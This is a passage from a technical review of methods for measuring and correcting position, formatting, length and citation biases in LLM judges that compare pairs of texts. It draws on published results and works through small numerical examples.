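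The paper tests two kinds of expert. One gives the soft Bradley-Terry model described earlier. The other assumes that score differences are normally distributed, with a mean that increases linearly with the judge's probability. With this second expert, ordinary least squares gives the best scores directly. The table shows average correlations with human ratings over the four SummEval qualities.

| Judge | 48 comparisons, win ratio | 48 comparisons, average probability | 48 comparisons, soft Bradley-Terry | All 240, soft Bradley-Terry |
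|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 21.6 | 24.0 | 26.8 | 28.4 |
| Llama2-13B | 30.8 | 33.7 | 37.7 | 39.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 29.7 | 31.1 | 33.2 | 37.7 |
| FlanT5-3B | 34.1 | 38.4 | 42.6 | 44.3 |
| FlanT5-11B | 31.2 | 34.7 | 38.5 | 40.5 |

With 48 comparisons, a fifth of the total, four of the five judges came within 2 points of their full result, and Mistral-7B fell 4.5 points below its own. The win ratio lost between 6 and 10 points with the same comparisons.

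The saving in calls is less clear than the saving in comparisons. The full set of 240 counts each order separately, which suggests one call per comparison. But the paper also describes judging both orders by default. If the two orders were averaged before sampling, 48 comparisons could require up to 96 calls.

The product-of-experts methods gained about half a point when the comparisons were chosen deliberately. In the least-squares version, the most useful next comparison is between the two texts whose score difference is most uncertain. That uncertainty depends only on which pairs have already been compared, so the researcher can plan every comparison before calling the judge.

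The savings are much greater on large collections. When Llama2-7B judged the coherence of HANNA stories, the soft Bradley-Terry ranking reached a correlation of 41.3 using five comparisons per story and 41.6 using 50. Five per story makes 5,280 comparisons, or 10,560 calls in both orders, less than 1 percent of the full set.

Fathullah and Gales's results also suggest that judging a new pair usually helps more than judging the same pair again in swapped order, and larger judges showed the same pattern as the small ones described earlier. To reach 90 percent of the full correlation on SummEval, Qwen2.5-7B needed 27 to 36 calls with single-order probabilities and 40 to 43 with probabilities averaged over both orders, depending on the quality being judged. Qwen2.5-14B needed 26 to 34 calls with single-order probabilities and 40 to 46 with averaged ones.

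The rule for choosing pairs mattered even more. When Qwen2.5-7B judged coherence with single-order probabilities, choosing the pair most likely to be ranked in the wrong order took 36 calls, while an earlier rule that minimized the overall uncertainty of the scores took 73.

### Estimating the bias and subtracting it

Judging new pairs in one order leaves the bias in each verdict. If the judge returns probabilities, the researcher can estimate the bias from all the calls together and subtract it. With least squares, the procedure in the product-of-experts paper has three steps:

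1. Judge each chosen pair once, in random order, and record the probability p that the first text wins.
2. Calculate β, the mean of p over all the calls.
3. Use p − β instead of p − 0.5 as the evidence that the first text is better.

The scores are then the values of s that minimize

Σ (sᵢ − sⱼ − (p_ij − β))²

where text i came first in each comparison. The estimate of β is valid only if the order is random. The texts in first place are then no better on average than those in second, so any difference between β and 0.5 must come from the judge. If a researcher always puts the newer system first and it really is better, β will include part of its advantage, and step 3 will subtract it.

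Liusie and colleagues report that the mean probability given to the first text is 0.78 for Llama2-7B and 0.51 for Mistral-7B. Subtracting these means corrects for the bias. If Llama2-7B gives the first text a probability of 0.70, the result is −0.08, which slightly favors the second text. The same probability from Mistral-7B leaves 0.19 in favor of the first. As these means suggest, the bias term greatly improved Llama2-7B's one-order rankings and hardly changed Mistral-7B's. Llama2-7B was more biased but judged story coherence better, with a correlation of 41.6 against Mistral-7B's 38.9 when both had 50 comparisons per story in both orders.

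One-order judging with the bias term roughly matched both-order judging on the HANNA story ratings. It was often ahead with few comparisons, and both-order judging was sometimes slightly ahead with more. But the paper's main example is Mistral-7B, which had almost no bias to remove, so this comparison is better evidence for the value of judging new pairs than for the bias term. The improvement in Llama2-7B is the better test of the term.

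In the soft Bradley-Terry version, the correction is a constant added to the log-odds, like b in the earlier sections. The paper approximates it by the log-odds of the mean probability. Suppose b is 2, and the first text is better by 2 in half the pairs and worse by 2 in the other half. The log-odds that the judge picks it are then 4 or 0, or probabilities of 0.982 and 0.5. Their mean is 0.741, which has log-odds of 1.05, about half the true bias.

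Fathullah and Gales avoid this problem by fitting the constant, which they call a home advantage, together with the scores. They don't report how much the constant improved their rankings.

Cai and colleagues fit a separate constant for each judge and work out when the data are sufficient to estimate it. Swapped copies make this easy, but they aren't necessary. Suppose three texts have scores of 2, 1 and 0, b is 0.5, and the judge sees each pair once:

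| First text | Second text | Log-odds that the first wins |
|---|---|---|
| X (score 2) | Y (score 1) | 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 |
| Y (score 1) | Z (score 0) | 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 |
| Z (score 0) | X (score 2) | −2 + 0.5 = −1.5 |

When we add the log-odds for X against Y, Y against Z, and Z against X, the score differences cancel and leave 3b. The sum is 1.5, so b is 0.5.

Some designs provide no such check. If two new systems always come first against two old ones, and no two systems from the same group are compared, adding the same amount to both new systems' scores has the same effect as increasing b, and asking more questions cannot separate the two. Papers that always show their own system first against several baselines have this problem.

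A few swapped comparisons can be enough to correct for position bias. Cai and colleagues tested their framework, DIAL, with five order-sensitive judges on Chatbot Arena, MT-Bench and PandaLM, another set of answer pairs with human preferences. DIAL combines the judges' verdicts with a limited number of human comparisons to predict what other people will prefer. Its predictions stayed stable when only 5 percent of the pairs were in swapped order, while those of a simpler model that pooled the judges and ignored order became much worse. DIAL also stayed stable when the researchers added eight artificial judges that chose by position alone, but a version without the order terms did not. Because DIAL uses only verdicts from the judges, it also works with services that don't return probabilities.

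### How much one corrected call can recover

If the position bias were constant and known, a second call would be redundant, because subtracting the bias from one call's log-odds would give the quality difference. The second call therefore adds information about how far the bias for a particular pair departs from the average, and it averages out some random noise.

*Teacher-Student Training for Debiasing* (Liusie, Fathullah and Gales, 2024) measures how much of the benefit of judging both orders a constant correction captures. It compares the accuracy of single-order verdicts with and without a correction, and of verdicts from probabilities averaged over both orders. The correction reweights the probabilities until each position receives half the total on average, so it is closely related to threshold correction. The table shows mean pair accuracy over the four SummEval qualities, calculated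 from the paper's results.

| Judge | One order | One order, corrected | Both orders averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlanT5-3B | 69.3% | 69.9% | 71.2% |
| FlanT5-11B | 62.6% | 67.2% | 69.3% |
| Llama2-chat-7B | 60.8% | 61.7% | 64.1% |
| Llama2-chat-13B | 64.2% | 66.5% | 67.9% |

For the two larger models, the correction captured more than 60 percent of the improvement from judging both orders, but for the two smaller ones it captured less than 30 percent. FlanT5-3B had little average bias to remove, but the order still changed its probabilities in ways that differed from pair to pair. Averaging was the most accurate method for all four judges, by 1.4 to 2.4 points over the corrected single call. This gap is a reasonable estimate of what the second call adds for single pairs, at least with judges of this generation.

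A second call can also bring the judge's confidence closer to its accuracy. For FlanT5-3B on coherence, Fathullah and Gales found an average gap of 9.8 percentage points with one order and 2.8 with both. Rescaling the one-order probabilities reduced the gap to 1.0 without a second call. Rescaling moves all the probabilities toward 50% or all of them away from it, so it never changes a winner. It requires human ratings, and Fathullah and Gales fitted it to the same collection on which they measured the gap, so the gap would probably be larger on other data.

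A constant correction fails when the bias points in different directions on different pairs. In *Adaptive Repetition for Mitigating Position Bias in LLM-Based Ranking*, Vardasbi, Penha and colleagues (2025) judged pairs 12 times in each order with three unnamed models. On the Emerton-DPO preference pairs, the first model gave consistent verdicts on 37 percent of pairs, favored the first answer on 30 percent and favored the second on 33 percent. Its average bias was therefore close to zero, so subtracting it would have changed almost nothing, even though order affected most of the verdicts. A constant would be much more useful for the third model on a set of programming answers, where it favored the first answer on 65 percent of pairs and the second on 4 percent.

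When a researcher compares systems, biases that vary from pair to pair mostly average out, unless they depend on something that differs between the systems, such as answer length. To reach a verdict on a single pair, the researcher has to have it judged in both orders.

### Stopping when the verdicts settle

Asking the judge once in each order leaves a tie whenever the two verdicts conflict. Repeating both prompts many times and taking the majority verdict can break the tie. Vardasbi and colleagues found that accuracy stopped improving at about 24 calls, 12 in each order, and looked for a way to stop sooner.

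Their method asks the judge once in each order and stops if the verdicts agree. Otherwise, it repeats both prompts until one answer has more votes than the other, up to a limit of 24 calls. It relies on the observation that, for almost every pair, at least one order produces the same verdict every time. Exceptions made up 0.7 to 6.3 percent of each set. The pattern probably arises because the verdict is stable when the judge's preference and its position bias favor the same text, and varies when they conflict.

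For example, the judge may choose answer X all three times when X is first, but choose Y twice and then X when Y is first. After these six calls, X leads by four votes to two. If the verdicts with X first never change, X can't lose its majority, so more calls would be wasted.

| Method | Preference pairs, average calls for the three models | Search results, average calls for the three models |
|---|---|---|
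| One call in each order | 2, 2, 2 | 2, 2, 2 |
| Early stopping | 3.6, 3.3, 9.4 | 3.6, 3.1, 4.8 |
| Early stopping with confidence | 2.7, 2.6, 4.7 | 2.7, 2.4, 2.9 |
| Fixed repetition | 24, 24, 24 | 24, 24, 24 |

Early stopping was as accurate as the full 24 calls and used 81 percent fewer on average, or about 4.6 calls. That is still more than twice the two calls needed to judge a pair once in each order, so early stopping saves calls only when judgments are being repeated.

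Both early-stopping methods were clearly more accurate than one call in each order. Some of that advantage may come from the scoring. Every pair in these sets had a known better answer, so a tie could never be correct. Averaging the probabilities from the first two calls would also break most ties, but Vardasbi and colleagues didn't test that.

The version with confidence prompts the judge to state its confidence and uses the answer to limit the number of repeats. It needs a model that predicts the gap between the two answers' vote shares from the stated confidence. The researchers fitted this model on 10 percent of the pairs, each judged 24 times. They report a saving of 87 percent and say that the average includes the fitting calls. However, if a tenth of the pairs take 24 calls and the rest take at least two, the average must be at least 4.2, and five of the six published averages are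 lower than that. If the figures leave out the fitting calls, including them would raise the overall average to about 5.1, slightly more than the simpler method's. The extra calls would matter less if researchers could reuse the fitted model on many later pairs.

Early stopping suits cases where a single verdict has to name a winner and the service returns only text. It works only if the judge's answers vary between repeated calls. Claude Haiku 4.5 almost never changed its verdict in Ayyagari's repeated tests. If it were that consistent in both orders, a pair on which the two orders disagreed would use every allowed call and still end in a tie.

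### Training a student model

A researcher who expects to judge many similar texts can run an LLM judge in both orders once and train a smaller model on the results. In *Teacher-Student Training for Debiasing*, the teacher is an LLM judge whose probabilities are averaged over both orders. The student, which is the smaller model, is trained to give that average whichever text comes first.

With p′ as the averaged probability and q as the student's answer, training minimizes

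p′ ln(p′ / q) + (1 − p′) ln((1 − p′) / (1 − q))

which is zero when q equals p′. Training requires no human labels. When a service returns only text, the researcher can use sampled verdicts from randomly ordered prompts as targets, because their average approaches p′.

The paper describes two kinds of student. One predicts the averaged probability from the texts alone, so it needs no further calls to the large teacher model. The other also receives the teacher's verdict from a single order and learns when to correct it. This requires one call per pair but makes the student's task easier. Liusie and colleagues report that students with 330 million parameters could outperform much larger teachers that judged in only one order.

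Training also requires calls to the judge. The researchers trained on 70 SummEval articles, and judging every pair from those articles in both orders takes 16,800 calls. Compared with continuing to judge both orders, the independent student would save that many calls after another 70 articles, and the correcting student after 140. A one-off evaluation of 100 articles would therefore save few calls or none.

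The student also repeats the teacher's mistakes, including any preference that remains after averaging, because at best it reproduces the averaged verdicts. SummEval's training and test articles have summaries from the same 16 systems, which makes the test easier than judging a new system would be. This approach best suits a steady stream of similar pairs, such as daily checks on one product. A researcher would need to check the student again whenever the texts or the task changed.

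### Splitting and merging the answers

In *Split and Merge*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) try to weaken the bias by changing the prompt. Their system, PORTIA, cuts each answer into the same number of segments and interleaves them. The judge reads the first part of answer A, the first part of answer B, the second part of A, and so on, so neither answer comes entirely before the other.

PORTIA splits the answers at sentence boundaries into segments of roughly equal length and runs the judge in both orders. If the verdicts agree, it stops. Otherwise, it searches for the split that gives corresponding segments the most words in common and runs the judge in both orders again. If the verdicts still conflict, the pair has no result. This takes two to four calls, so it never costs less than ordinary both-order judging with the same model.

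The table shows how often six judges gave the same verdict in both orders when they directly chose the better of two MT-Bench answers. The last column gives the consistency expected if a judge independently judged each pair twice in the original order.

| Judge | Original layout | PORTIA | Two independent tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | 28% | 83% | 49% |
| Llama 2 | 36% | 69% | 60% |
| ChatGLM2 | 38% | 62% | 62% |
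| Qwen | 63% | 78% | 86% |
| GPT-3.5 | 78% | 89% | 95% |
| GPT-4 | 93% | 97% | 100% |

Part of the increase comes from PORTIA's second attempt, which would raise the consistency of a judge that picked between two answers at random from 50 to 75 percent. Claude 2 and Llama 2 improved by more than a second attempt could explain, so the new layout probably helped them. For the other four judges, the second attempt could explain the whole increase, although repeated judgments of the same pair are rarely independent.

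The savings that Li and colleagues report come from using a cheaper judge. GPT-3.5 with PORTIA agreed with GPT-4 on 88 percent of verdicts at 9.57 percent of the cost. In a study with five people, it also agreed with their judgments more often than GPT-4 without PORTIA did. These prices and models date from 2023, but whenever a cheap judge costs a tenth as much as a strong one, four calls to the cheap judge cost 40 percent as much as one call to the strong one.

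## Errors that remain after both orders are judged

Judging both orders corrects for a text's position in the prompt, but not for a judge's bias toward features such as bullet points or extra length, because those features stay with the text when the order is swapped.

In the model used so far, averaging removes the position bias b and leaves d, the judge's own preference between two texts. Suppose d consists of q, the difference in quality as people see it, and m, a bonus for formatting. Averaging then leaves m unchanged.

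For example, suppose the formatted text is slightly worse (q = −0.5), the judge's bias toward formatting is m = 1.2, and its position bias is b = 0.4. The log-odds that the formatted text wins are 1.1 when it comes first and 0.3 when it comes second, so it wins in both orders. The worse text therefore wins under both averaging and the tie-on-disagreement rule. If b were 1, the log-odds would be 1.7 and −0.3, and the result under the tie-on-disagreement rule would be a tie. A judge with less position bias therefore makes this mistake more consistently.

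### Formatting and length

Soumik tested the effect of formatting with 50 questions. Each had one answer, written both in markdown, with headings, lists and bold type, and in plain prose. The bias score is the share of verdicts for the markdown version minus the share for the prose version, averaged over both orders. Soumik and another person also chose between the versions for 30 of the questions.

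| Judge | Bias score, both orders | Markdown chosen, 30 pairs | Prose chosen, 30 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 97% | 3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.72 | 90% | 10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.68 | 83% | 17% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 0.40 | 73% | 3% |
| GPT-4o | 0.10 | 53% | 40% |
| Two people | | 57% | 43% |

The two people agreed on only 53 percent of the pairs, so they had no clear shared preference, while four of the five judges did. Soumik left out a third volunteer, who had picked the first response all 30 times.

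The human sample is very small, and the judges' figures for the 30 pairs probably come from prompts that showed the markdown version first. That may be why Llama's net preference is 0.70 on those pairs but 0.40 when averaged over both orders. Order can't fully explain the gap for the two Gemini models and Claude, because their scores stay near 0.7 after averaging.

Applying the tie-on-disagreement rule changed the style scores by no more than 0.06. This is expected, because a flip adds nothing to the net score under either method. Asking for step-by-step reasoning helped more, lowering Claude's score from 0.68 to 0.49 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 0.76 to 0.60.

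Judges differ more on length. Soumik paired short answers with versions that were almost three times as long and added detail but no new facts. Llama (0.44), Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.40) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (0.24) favored the longer version, GPT-4o was close to neutral (−0.04), and Claude slightly favored the shorter one (−0.12). These scores aren't averaged over positions, and the longer answer came first in 34 of the 50 pairs, so order may account for a small part of them. When the shorter answer was a copy of the longer one cut off partway, all five judges chose the complete answer at least 88 percent of the time.

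### Citations and order effects

A feature of the text can also reveal an order effect. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (Zhao, Wang and Chen, 2026) introduces TraceJudgeBench, a set of answer pairs for testing how judges react to citations. In its simplest pairs, both answers have the same content, but one also displays source titles, citation markers or quoted evidence, so a judge should call the pair a tie.

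Across 200 pairs from HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one article, the judges often chose the cited answer. This result combines judgments from both orders.

| Judge | Cited answer wins | Plain answer wins | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 85.8% | 0.0% | 14.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50.9% | 0.2% | 48.8% |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 47.2% | 0.3% | 52.5% |

The order also affected how often the judges chose the cited answer. GPT-5.5's rate differed by 2.7 percentage points between the two orders. According to the appendix, the gaps were larger for Claude and DeepSeek, but it gives no figures for them. Zhao and colleagues then gave Claude and DeepSeek pairs of identical plain answers. Claude called a tie in all 1,200 comparisons and DeepSeek in all 400. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the order effect depends on citations and isn't a general position bias.

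The control doesn't establish that, because ties on identical texts can hide a constant position bias, as with Soumik's identical answers. In the earlier model with a quality difference θ, a tie tendency τ and a position bias β, the same bias produces a gap between the two orders once citations give one text an advantage and make a tie less likely. With β = 0.3, θ = 2 and τ = 2, the cited text wins 57 percent of the time from first place and 42 percent from second. A better control would use two plain answers with the same content but different wording.

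Averaging would remove the gap between the two orders, since each answer comes first equally often, but it would not remove the preference for citations. GPT-5.5 would still choose the cited answer 85.8 percent of the time. Its rates in the two orders imply that the cited answer won in both orders on at least 72 percent of pairs, and all of those verdicts would stand under the tie-on-disagreement rule. If citations also change the strength of the position bias, part of that change remains after averaging, as shown in the earlier algebra for order-specific bias.

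The preference extends beyond length. Zhao and colleagues added different kinds of material to one answer in each pair and measured its win rate minus the plain answer's, in percentage points.

| Material added | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | DeepSeek V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full citations | +74.2 | +51.5 | +46.8 |
| Source names only | +58.8 | +28.2 | +9.5 |
| Evidence text only | −83.8 | −1.2 | −16.5 |
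| Padding | −99.5 | −99.8 | −92.2 |

All three judges almost always rejected padded answers, but adding source names alone was enough to get them to choose an answer. In a set of more natural pairs, GPT-5.5 chose the answer with citations 93.5 percent of the time. Two annotators checked 200 of those pairs, and both called the answers equivalent in 183.

A stricter prompt can suppress the preference, but it can also make judges miss real differences between answers. Zhao and colleagues built 100 pairs in which both answers were correct but the plain one gave more complete support, and both annotators preferred the plain answer in 91. Under an ordinary prompt, the three judges chose the plain answer at least 99.5 percent of the time. When the prompt put correctness first and told the judges to ignore citation style, GPT-5.5 still chose the plain answer 99 percent of the time, but Claude chose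 it 71.5 percent of the time and DeepSeek 79 percent. The remaining verdicts were ties.

All three judges reached at least 97 percent when one call rewrote both answers without citation formatting and a second compared the results. The two calls together cost more than five times as much as a single call. The rewriting step also records missing support, so it may do part of the judging.

### Cycles

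Averaging the two orders of each pair doesn't make different pairs consistent with each other. A judge may prefer X to Y for its accuracy, Y to Z for its detail and Z to X for its style. If each of those preferences has an averaged probability of 0.6, every pair has a winner but no ranking fits all three preferences. A Bradley-Terry model gives the texts equal scores, because each has an average win probability of 0.5.

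Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, measured how often a judge's preferences still form a cycle after averaging over both orders, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. The judges compared three models' answers to AlpacaEval instructions in pairs, judging each pair twice in each order. GPT-4-Turbo's averaged preferences formed cycles on 4.0 to 8.5 percent of instructions, most often when the three models were of similar quality. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, the rate was 21 to 23 percent. Choosing each winner at random would produce cycles 25 percent of the time, so GPT-3.5-Turbo's averaged preferences were hardly more consistent than chance.

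Position bias contributes to cycles, in which a judge prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, but doesn't fully explain them. With GPT-4-Turbo, some cycles remained even when every pair had the same winner in both orders. Averaging the judgments from both orders produced 17 to 44 percent fewer cycles than using a single random order for GPT-4-Turbo, but slightly more for GPT-3.5-Turbo. Step-by-step reasoning reduced position bias but increased the number of inconsistent preferences.

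Cycles on single instructions largely disappear when whole systems are compared. Xu and colleagues found none among 20 models after averaging GPT-4-Turbo's preferences over all the instructions. But the choice of opponent still affected the rankings. When each of the 20 models served in turn as the fixed opponent, only a fifth of the models kept the same rank throughout. Some of the changes in rank are probably swaps between nearly equal models.

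Qian and colleagues define a cycle rate as the number of three-text cycles divided by the number of groups of three. They show most of their rates only in charts, but give one as a number, an average of 0.44 across eight judges for engagingness on TopicalChat. That figure can't come from order-averaged verdicts, because six replies form 20 groups of three, and at most eight of those can be cycles when each pair has a single winner, a rate of 0.40.

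The rate therefore seems to come from the raw probabilities, where i and j can each beat the other when placed first. Position bias alone then creates cycles. A judge that ignored the content and chose the first text 60 percent of the time would have an expected rate of 2 × 0.6³ = 0.43. The results from Xu and colleagues are better evidence of what remains after combining both orders.

### Giving consistent judges more weight

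Qian and colleagues also use the judges' consistency to combine them. Their model, BT-σ, extends the soft Bradley-Terry model so that judge k prefers text i to text j with probability

σ((sᵢ − sⱼ) / cₖ)

Here cₖ (σₖ in the paper) is a number for each judge. When cₖ is small, the judge's probabilities respond strongly to differences in the hidden scores s. The model estimates the scores and all the cₖ together from the order-averaged probabilities, without human ratings.

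With eight judges, BT-σ modestly raised the mean correlation with human ratings compared with weighting the judges equally, from 49.4 to 50.5 on SummEval and from 58.5 to 59.9 on TopicalChat. Gemma-2-9B alone reached 50.4 on SummEval, and 63.7 on TopicalChat when the ranking used only the winners of its averaged comparisons. A researcher would need some human ratings to know in advance to choose Gemma.

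The learned reliability, 1/cₖ, correlates more strongly with a judge's consistency than with its agreement with human ratings. The correlation with a low cycle rate was 0.90 on SummEval and 0.93 on TopicalChat, compared with 0.72 and 0.67 for agreement with human ratings. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that if most judges are consistent and share a bias, such as a preference for long answers, the combined ranking may keep it.

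Adding judges doesn't necessarily help either. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026), five judges compared nine systems that Chatbot Arena visitors had also voted on. The two best judges each ordered 2 of the 36 pairs of systems differently from the voters, while the majority vote of all five ordered 4 pairs differently.

### The order of scores in a rubric

Swapping the two texts doesn't change the order in which a rubric lists the possible scores, so any bias from that order affects both calls.

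*Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* measures this bias by putting each of five scores in every place in the list equally often. An unbiased judge would choose each place 20 percent of the time. On SummEval, GPT-OSS-20B chose the first place 27.8 percent of the time, while Gemma-3-27B chose the last 31.4 percent of the time and the first 11.5 percent. Telling the judges to ignore the order had almost no effect. Adding two worked examples, one for each end of the scale, reduced the bias by about a third.

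Averaging over different list orders, instead of repeating one fixed order, changed the top-ranked candidate on 15 to 41 percent of prompts. Many of these changes probably happened because averaging breaks ties between candidates that receive the same whole-number score under a fixed order. Position bias doesn't explain all of them, because even the least biased judge, GPT-OSS-120B, changed its top candidate on 21 to 38 percent of prompts.

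When one prompt asks for scores on several qualities, their order can also affect the scores. In experiments that scored one text at a time, moving a quality to a different place in the list shifted its average score by as much as 0.80 points on a five-point scale. The effect on which text wins may be smaller when a prompt scores two texts together, because a shift that affects both equally would cancel in the comparison.

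### Consistent verdicts and correct verdicts

A judge with a low flip rate, whose verdicts rarely change when the answers are swapped, can still have a strong bias of another kind. *mimeo* (2026), which tests AI agents equipped with skills drawn from experts' public work, found that the two judges with an overall preference for stereotyped answers were also the two least affected by a swap on the same question. The pattern held in both experiments, but two judges are too few to show that the two tendencies usually occur together.

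A consistent judge can disagree with people without being wrong. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), which compares AI-generated research ideas, GPT-5.6 Sol kept at least 89 percent of its verdicts on novelty, feasibility and expected effectiveness when the order was swapped. With both orders combined, it matched human verdicts exactly 63.7 percent of the time, while two people matched each other exactly 44 percent of the time. It named the opposite winner in 10 percent of cases, so most of its disagreements with people were about whether to call a tie.

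Human preferences can also be unreliable. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* reports that when answers were complex and of high quality, qualified annotators were often inconsistent and sometimes preferred A to B, B to C, and C to A. A judge can also agree with people because it shares their tastes. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, two low-cost judges agreed with Arena voters more closely than two larger ones did, but this doesn't show that their verdicts were more correct.

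Soumik's ten maths questions show a consistent bias more clearly. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the markdown version in all 20 comparisons, ten in each order, so its flip rate was 0 and its first-place rate was 0.5. But the two versions of each answer had the same content, and the two people in Soumik's check chose markdown only 57 percent of the time. Their sample wasn't limited to maths, where lists and headings may help readers more, so people might have chosen markdown more often on these ten questions. A researcher who asked people to review only the pairs with conflicting verdicts would not have sent them any of these ten.
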